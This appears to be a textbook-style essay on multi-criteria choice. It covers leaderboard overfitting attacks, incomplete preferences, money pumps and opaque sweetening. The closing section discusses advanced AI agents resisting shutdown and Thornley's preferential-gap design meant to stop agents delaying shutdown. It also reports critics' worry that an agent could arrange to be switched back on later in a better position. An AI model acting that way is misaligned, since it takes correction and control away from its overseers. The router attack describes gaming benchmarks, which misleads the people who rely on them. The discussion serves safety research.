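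Strict dominance can also fail because of a trivial exception, as when Britain's Lorenz curve was above Sweden's everywhere except at one point. In *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) therefore measure how close one language model comes to dominating another. With a single metric, they sort each model's results from worst to best, square the gaps between results at the same rank, and calculate what share of the total comes from ranks where the first model is behind. A share of 0 means full dominance, and an analyst can accept any share below a small limit. With several metrics, they match the two models' results so that the shortfalls are as small as possible.

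### How a published front helps developers overfit

A leaderboard best serves users with different weights by publishing the whole front or letting them set the weights themselves. But *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the more a leaderboard reveals, the easier it is for developers to *overfit*, or fit their models to the quirks of one particular set of questions.

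Suppose a developer makes a hundred random changes to a model, tests each version on the same hidden questions and keeps the ones that score best. Some of those versions were just lucky. The developer never sees the questions, but the scores reveal information about them, which accumulates over many submissions.

A leaderboard with one score can limit how much information leaks about its test data by reporting a new score only when it clearly beats the record. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a new record must be at least 0.1 higher than the last, at most 11 models can ever hold the record, no matter how many developers submit models.

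With several criteria, a model can set a record under some weights but not others. Suppose three models arrive in turn with scores of (0.9, 0.1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9). At equal weights, the second beats the first by 0.6 to 0.5, and the third, at 0.5, beats neither. But the third is well ahead if only the second criterion counts. Each model sets a record under some choice of weights, so each reveals something about the hidden questions. Allouah and Duchi call the longest possible run of such records the *frontier capacity* and prove that it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

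They then ask how many test questions a leaderboard needs to accurately report the best score so far, under any weighting a user requests, after k submissions that may each depend on earlier feedback. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to log k. Once the number of criteria exceeds a certain multiple of log k, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to √k. If submissions increase from 10,000 to a million, log k rises by half, while √k rises tenfold. The √k growth is as fast as if the leaderboard had to report an accurate score for every submission, and it stays that fast even if the leaderboard publishes only the winner's name.

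#### Attacks on four benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested the danger with a deliberately simple attack on stored results from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker picks two existing models and creates thousands of *routers*, each of which sends every question to one of the two at random, so none has any skill at choosing between them. The attacker submits them all, keeps those that look promising from the feedback, and builds a final router that sends each question to the model most of the kept routers chose. The final router accumulates lucky guesses about the test questions, but these guesses don't help on new questions.

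Each benchmark was tested with the same routers under two kinds of feedback. With front feedback, the leaderboard showed a router's scores only if no earlier submission dominated it. With single-score feedback, it showed a router's average score only if that score was a new record. The score gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the best published score and the best score on fresh questions. The table gives the gap that one trial in ten exceeded. A false winner is a final router that came first on the reused questions but not on the fresh ones.

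| Benchmark | Criteria | Score gap: front | Score gap: single score | False winners: front | False winners: single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61% |
| Average | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95% | 49% |

The final router did not come first on fresh questions in any trial. HELM Lite shows most clearly how the attack works. It has ten criteria, and the number of undominated routers grows quickly as criteria are added, so on average 12,964 of the roughly 32,800 routers were undominated when they arrived and had their scores published. With a single score, almost no routers had their scores published. However, the results for LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard show that using a single score does not always prevent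 the attack.

Allouah and Duchi do not claim that ordinary developers overfit this badly. Developers don't improve real models by submitting thousands of random routers, and earlier studies of ordinary use were reassuring. One examined more than a hundred machine-learning competitions and found little serious overfitting. But those studies mostly concerned leaderboards with one score, and companies now have strong commercial reasons to game the rankings. To find out how often such overfitting occurs, researchers would have to trace which comparisons developers respond to and retest the resulting models on new questions.

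#### Publishing less of the front

Allouah and Duchi's remedy, the *Frontier Ladder*, publishes a new model's scores only if the model beats the published ones by a clear margin under at least one weighting. It also adds a little random noise to the decisions and the published scores so that no single hidden question affects them much. With this method, when there are few criteria, the required number of questions grows roughly in line with log k.

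The margin was tested by itself on the four benchmarks. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point cut the share of false winners from 93 to 67 per cent with front feedback, and from 56 to 8 per cent with a single score. Larger margins reduced that share further but eventually hid real improvements.

The rule also leaves out unsupported models. Like flat B, these may be the only options that suit a user who requires a minimum score on each criterion.

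A leaderboard can instead support fewer weightings. If users may compare models on only one criterion at a time, the frontier capacity grows linearly with the number of criteria instead of exponentially, but the leaderboard doesn't help anyone who cares about a mixture of criteria. New questions would expose false winners without hiding anything. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions for a related reason, to keep them out of training data. But someone has to write the new questions and retest the old models on them before users can compare old models with new ones.

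## Choosing when no exchange rate between two goods exists

Someone comparing language models may not have decided how much accuracy a second of waiting is worth, but could probably settle on a figure. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody describes a harder choice, that of a student torn between law school and a doctorate in philosophy. Law would bring her money, holidays and status, and philosophy would bring intellectual satisfaction, lazy mornings and independence. She prefers neither career to the other, and an extra $1,000 a year in law leaves her just as torn.

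The *small-improvement test* distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. Someone who is *indifferent* between two options likes them equally, so any improvement to one settles the choice. Someone with a *preferential gap* neither prefers one option nor likes them equally, and some small improvements don't settle the choice. The philosopher Elliott Thornley contrasts the two in *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post about arguments in AI safety. An extra dollar settles the choice between two pots of ten dollar bills, but it may not settle the choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album.

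A single choice can't reveal a gap in a person's preferences, because someone who has to choose may pick at random. Standard decision theory rules out such gaps with the axiom of *completeness*, which requires that, for any two options, a person likes at least one at least as much as the other.

### Four explanations of the test

The test shows that the student is not indifferent between the careers, but it doesn't show why. The simplest explanation is that they are *incomparable* for her, meaning that each is better in some respects, but neither is better overall, nor are they equally good.

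The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options are comparable but *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. One of her arguments starts from a dreadful career in philosophy, which is plainly worse than a good career in law. Suppose the philosophy career improves in tiny steps until it is the one the student is considering. No tiny step seems enough to make a comparable pair incomparable, so the final pair should be comparable too.

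The philosopher John Broome explains such cases by vagueness. Just as nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald, perhaps nobody can say exactly how much more interesting a job must be to make up for a lower salary. Each way of making "better career" precise gives a definite answer, but nothing determines which way is right. Gustafsson (2015), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the difference between incomplete and indeterminate preferences matters for the arguments about exploitation described below.

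Finally, she may have a definite preference without knowing it. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if he had known exactly how much he would help the war effort and how much his mother would suffer, he would probably have been just as torn. Wang adds that a minority of philosophers still think all such difficulty comes from lack of knowledge.

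Ignorance alone does not easily explain the test's result. Someone who thinks law is as likely to be better for her as worse, and by the same amount, should regard the two careers as equally good bets, so an extra $1,000 for one of them should decide her choice. To remain undecided, she would also have to lack definite probabilities.

### Agreement among utility functions

Preferences with gaps can still be orderly. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that they amount to agreement among a set of utility functions. A *utility function* gives each prize a number, and a *lottery* gives each prize a probability. The theorem drops completeness but keeps three other standard assumptions:

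- *Transitivity*: if she likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, she likes p at least as much as r.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change her preference between them.
- *Continuity*: if a comparison holds all the way along a sequence of lotteries, it also holds at the limit.

There is then a set U of utility functions such that she likes p at least as much as q exactly when

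average of u under p ≥ average of u under q, for every u in U.

If one function is enough, her preferences are complete and this is ordinary expected utility theory.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with finitely many prizes. Independence makes her comparison of p and q depend only on the differences between their probabilities. Adding two improvements, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another improvement, so the improvements form a convex cone. Continuity means the cone includes its edges. Such a cone is the region on one side of each of a collection of flat boundaries, and the direction of each boundary gives a utility function, much as a flat boundary gave the weights for a point on a convex front. Dubra and colleagues proved the result for any compact set of prizes and showed that the set of functions is unique in a well-defined sense.

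A set of weightings is a simple case. Suppose the student gives law 8 for money and 2 for interest, and philosophy 3 for money and 7 for interest. Her set contains every weight on money from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Weight on money | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy (3, 7) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Law (8, 2) | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Law with a small raise (9, 2) | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Law with a large raise (11, 2) | 5.6 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

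With the small raise, the weightings still disagree, so she prefers neither career. With the large raise, law comes out ahead under every weighting, so she prefers it. The whole set of weightings is a complete description of her preferences, and no single weighting is her true one. She prefers one career to another only when the whole set agrees, much as Sen ranked income distributions only when all reasonable measures agreed. When a clinic or a charity leaves a rate open, by contrast, the set is usually a list of candidates for the true weighting, and more information could shorten it.

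A raise of exactly 2.5 points makes law tie with philosophy at a weight of 0.4 and win at every higher weight. Under the theorem, this is a strict preference for law. A stricter definition would require a higher score under every function in the set. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) identifies which preferences have a compact set of functions that meets this definition.

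Real preferences may not satisfy the assumptions. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found incompleteness and intransitivity together in an experiment on choices under uncertainty. Models that allow both are possible in principle, but nobody has yet developed one into a form comparable to the standard theory or tested one on data.

### Two rules for what one may choose

When the functions in a chooser's set rank the options differently, she still has to choose one. *Maximality* allows any option unless she prefers another available one to it. A stricter rule, associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows only options that are best under at least one function in her set. For a set of weightings, these are the supported options.

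The rules give different results for flat B (4, 4) when the alternatives are A (9, 1) and C (1, 9). If the tenant's set contains all weightings, maximality allows B because some weightings put it ahead of A and others put it ahead of C, but Levi's rule excludes it because no weighting puts it ahead of both. The rules can agree when the set is narrower. For example, if her weight on cheapness runs only from 0.4 to 0.6, A and C each beat B throughout that range, so both rules exclude B.

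The case for Levi's rule depends on why the tenant's weighting is open. If she has a true weighting but doesn't know it, B is certainly not the best flat for her. The same holds if her weighting is vague, because every way of making it precise puts some other flat first. But if she has no weighting, there is no flat she prefers to B, and it is hard to say what mistake she makes by renting it.

### The money pump

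Defenders of completeness argue that people with gaps in their preferences can lose money and get nothing in return. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves someone with a worse version of what she could have kept for free.

The standard example involves circular preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic who would rather be a full professor than an associate professor, an associate professor than an assistant professor, and an assistant professor, the best-paid job, than a full professor. A dean charges him $20 for each swap. After three swaps he has his original job back and is $60 poorer.

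With a gap, two trades are enough. Suppose the student has an offer from a law firm.

1. Someone offers her a place in philosophy in exchange. She does not prefer law, so she may accept.
2. The same person then offers her the law job back at $1,000 less. She does not prefer philosophy to that either, so she may accept again.

She now has the job she started with, at a lower salary. But her preferences don't require her to make either trade. If she stops after the first, the would-be exploiter has only got her to swap one career for another. The objection is that nothing in her preferences prevents the loss.

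One reply is that she can look ahead. Someone with foresight usually predicts the last choice and works backwards from it, but the student cannot predict whether she would choose philosophy or the worse law job. Gustafsson argues that she should still refuse the first trade as a precaution, because accepting it could leave her with the worse law job and cannot lead to anything she prefers to the job she has.

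Thornley instead proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. The student can then accept the place in philosophy, but once she has given up the law job at full pay, she will refuse the same job at lower pay.

This policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that they are transitive and she knows what is coming. Suppose she turns down X to choose between Y and Z. With foresight, she does this only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the policy requires her to take Z. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and she would not have turned X down.

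Gustafsson had already rejected this kind of reply. He argues that once the student has given up the original law job, only the options she still has should guide her. Taking the worse law job is then not a mistake, since she does not prefer philosophy to it. If the sequence is irrational, the mistake must be the first trade. In his view, this holds even if she is certain that she would have stayed in philosophy, because whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what actually happens later.

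He then uses precaution itself to build a money pump that forces the student to pay. She has the law job and knows that the following offers will come in order. Her gap between law and philosophy is wide enough to remain after all these pay cuts.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law at $1,000 less | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Law at $2,000 less | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Philosophy | Offer 4 |
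| 4 | Philosophy at $1,000 less | Law at full pay |

At offer 4 she might go either way. At offer 3, refusing might leave her in philosophy on less money and cannot lead to anything she prefers to philosophy, so she accepts as a precaution. Offer 2 is then a choice between law at $2,000 less and philosophy, and she might go either way. At offer 1, refusing might leave her with law at $2,000 less and cannot lead to anything she prefers to law at $1,000 less. She therefore accepts the first offer and loses $1,000, although she could have kept her original job by refusing all four.

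With Thornley's policy she can safely refuse the first offer. Having refused law at $1,000 less, she would also refuse it at $2,000 less. She may then accept philosophy at full pay, which is no worse than anything she has turned down. If she refuses that too, she would also refuse it on less money and keep her original job. Either way, she avoids ending up with a worse version of something she could have had. The dispute is therefore about whether past refusals may influence a choice. Gustafsson's comparison with sunk costs seems too harsh. People who finish a bad film because they paid for the ticket do something they would rather not do, whereas the student uses her past choices only to decide between options when she prefers neither. Gustafsson also argues against sticking to plans in general, but someone willing to stick to them can avoid all these pumps.

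The result matters beyond completeness. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that preferences are complete.

### Opaque sweetening

Gaps are harder to handle when chance is involved. In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare described a puzzle called *opaque sweetening*, which Doody presents with two closed boxes. A coin toss has decided which box contains a voucher for a skiing holiday and which contains one for a beach holiday. A traveller has a gap between the two holidays, and adding $20 to either would not change that. Someone then adds $20 to the larger box.

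| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box with $20 | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Larger box without $20 | Skiing | Beach |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

According to one argument, she must prefer the larger box. Without the $20, it would offer the same prizes as the regular box with the same chances, so she should be indifferent between them. The $20 makes the larger box better however the coin landed.

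The opposing argument has two cases, one for each side of the coin. If it landed heads, she is choosing between skiing with $20 and the beach, and she has no preference. If it landed tails, she is choosing between the beach with $20 and skiing, and again she has no preference. She knows that she would not prefer the box with the $20 if she could look inside, so it seems odd to insist that she prefer it now.

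Doody shows that anyone who allows gaps must give up one of four principles:

- *Neutrality*: be indifferent between options that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
- *Strict dominance*: prefer an option if you prefer its outcome in every possible state of the world.
- *Sensitivity to sweetening*: if two options leave you indifferent and you prefer a third to one of them, prefer it to the other too.
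- *Never worse*: you need not prefer an option if there is no state in which you prefer its outcome.

Most of the debate is about Neutrality and Never Worse. Hare, Rabinowicz and Bader support something like Neutrality, and so reject Never Worse. Schoenfield, and Bales and colleagues, support Never Worse and reject Neutrality. They think it matters which outcome goes with which side of the coin, because that affects what the traveller can know about how the two boxes actually compare.

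Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that people should not always adopt an attitude just because they know they would have it with full information. Suppose one bet on a fair coin pays $2 on heads and $1 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails. Anyone who sees how the coin landed will prefer one of the bets, but before seeing it, a person should be indifferent between them.

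In their own argument, they consider each good separately. Under the first gamble, someone becomes a lawyer if a coin lands heads and a poet if it lands tails. The second gamble swaps the careers and adds $1 either way. If lawyers earn $50,000 more, the second gamble pays $49,999 less than the first on heads and $50,001 more on tails, an average gain of $1. The differences in fulfilment cancel out. The second gamble is therefore better for money and equally good for fulfilment, which is a strong reason to prefer it.

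They also show that one way of supporting Never Worse leads to cyclic preferences. Suppose the traveller compares three gambles over three equally likely states, and decides between each pair using only the states in which she prefers one outcome to the other.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Skiing + $20 | Beach | Skiing |
| G2 | Skiing | Skiing + $20 | Beach |
| G3 | Beach | Skiing | Skiing + $20 |

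Only state 1 counts when she compares G1 with G2, and it favours G1. Only state 2 counts between G2 and G3, and it favours G2. Only state 3 counts between G3 and G1, and it favours G3. So her preferences form a circle, although all three gambles offer the same prizes with the same chances. A defender of Never Worse can avoid this circle by saying only that she *may* lack a preference.

### Flipping a coin between two options

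A tenant who can't decide among A, B and C might toss a coin between A and C. Her average profile is then (5, 5). At any weight w on cheapness, the average weighted sum is

½(1 + 8w) + ½(9 − 8w) = 5,

while B scores 4. Every weighting therefore favours the coin toss over B. But if her set contains all weightings, she does not prefer A to B or C to B, and the toss can only give her A or C. If B is still vacant when the coin lands, she will not prefer the flat she has just won.

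Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, argues that something is wrong with such a preference. Under his principle of *Negative Dominance*, anyone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. People with complete preferences satisfy this principle under any reasonable theory. The tenant violates it if she prefers the coin toss to B.

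Perhaps people should not value gambles over several goods at their averages. A toss between (9, 9) and (1, 1) also averages (5, 5), but it offers a chance of something she clearly prefers to B. The average does not show that A and C each combine a high score with a low one.

*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) shows that this is not enough to avoid the conflict. In its example, Mira collects matchsticks and marbles. She values each in proportion to how many she has and is risk-neutral. The pair (4, −2) means gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles. Mira has no preference between keeping what she has, (0, 0), and either (4, −2) or (−2, 4).

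Suppose she satisfies independence and values a gamble at its average only when one good varies. The argument then has four steps.

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is as good to her as no change, and the same is true of marbles. By independence, so is a four-sided die that gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. Improve two sides of the die by changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). Mira prefers this improved die to no change.
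3. The outcomes (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks and average (−2, 4). The outcomes (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in marbles and average (4, −2). By independence, the improved die is as good as a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2).
4. Mira therefore prefers this coin toss to what she has, although she prefers neither of its outcomes.

Negative Dominance does not settle the puzzle of the boxes. The larger box might contain skiing with $20, and the regular box might contain plain skiing, which the traveller likes less. So someone can accept Negative Dominance and still insist on the larger box. But Never Worse implies that Mira may refuse the coin toss.

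Never Worse also conflicts with judging gambles over a single good by their average. Suppose that in one game Mira loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails, for an average of zero. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails, for an average gain of one marble. She should prefer the marble game. Compared with the matchstick game, it leaves her with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles on heads, and four fewer matchsticks and four more marbles on tails. But if she prefers neither game's result, whichever way the coin lands, Never Worse allows her to choose either game.

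The main positions have these costs.

| Position | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Agreement among utility functions, as in Dubra and colleagues | Negative Dominance and Never Worse |
| Lederman's alternative theory | Independence |
| Never Worse | Neutrality, independence and averaging a single good |
| All rational preferences are complete | Preferential gaps |

Lederman proves that his alternative theory is consistent and that Negative Dominance is compatible with preferring the larger box, but he doubts that the theory is ultimately correct. He calls requiring complete preferences the "nuclear option".

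Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They imagine a job offer with a choice between $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and a coin toss. The toss gives either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. It averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the fixed package is better on both. Someone who values money and holiday in proportion to their amount could reasonably prefer the fixed package to the toss, even if she does not prefer it to either of the toss's outcomes. Negative Dominance rules out this preference. They argue that someone who follows the principle cares about the overall ranking of outcomes instead of the money and holiday that the ranking is based on.

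Repetition weakens the case against the coin toss. Suppose the tenant moves every year, tosses a coin between A and C each time, and cares about her total scores. After two years she has an even chance of having lived in both flats, for a total of (10, 10). She prefers that to the (8, 8) she would get from two years in B, so Negative Dominance is no longer an argument against the tosses. Over 100 such choices, tossing the coin would beat B on both criteria about 99 per cent of the time. The conflict is therefore sharpest for choices that people make once, such as a career.

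### Preferential gaps in AI agents

Wang argues that AI agents built to optimise several objectives cannot recognise a hard choice. An agent that uses a weighted sum always finds a winner or an exact tie, while one that computes a Pareto front only lists the undominated options. Preventing an atrocity and eating a piece of cake can both be on the front if one criterion is lives and another is pleasure, although nobody would be torn between them. Two options that a person values equally can also both be on it. The agent therefore cannot use the front to tell a hard choice from a clear preference or from indifference.

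This limit applies to an agent with one weighting, or with only a Pareto front, but optimisation need not have it. An agent with a set of utility functions could run the small-improvement test itself, by checking whether the functions still disagree after one option improves slightly. Wang also explores an ensemble-based solution. The designers would still have to decide which functions belong in the set, since functions fitted to data may disagree only because the data are noisy. A further problem, according to Wang, is that an agent without the autonomy to change its objectives can only pick arbitrarily, whereas people can resolve a hard choice by deliberating and changing what they want.

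Some researchers argue that advanced agents will maximise expected utility and therefore tend to resist being shut down. In response, *There are no coherence theorems* argues that money pumps give little reason to expect complete preferences. Thornley has separately proposed, as a safety measure, designing agents with a gap between any two outcomes in which shutdown comes at different times. Such an agent would prefer five coins to three if shutdown came at noon in both cases, but would have no preference between five coins with shutdown at noon and twenty with shutdown in the evening. Thornley hopes that it would not spend coins to delay its shutdown.

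Gaps between outcomes are not enough for this, because an agent might prefer a gamble without preferring any of its outcomes, as Mira's case shows. The proposal therefore adds conditions on how the agent chooses under uncertainty.

Critics also object that the policy against money pumps could undo the gaps. Suppose the agent has turned down five coins with shutdown at noon, and must now choose between four coins with shutdown at noon and ten with shutdown in the evening. The policy rules out the four coins, so the agent takes the later shutdown, as if it preferred to keep running. As it turns down more options, it may behave more and more like an agent with complete preferences. Supporters reply that the policy never forces a choice between the best outcomes available for each shutdown time, so some gaps always remain. The critics are more concerned with how the agent behaves than with what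 its preferences allow. They worry that an agent that plans far enough ahead might accept a shutdown because it has arranged to be switched on again later in a better position.
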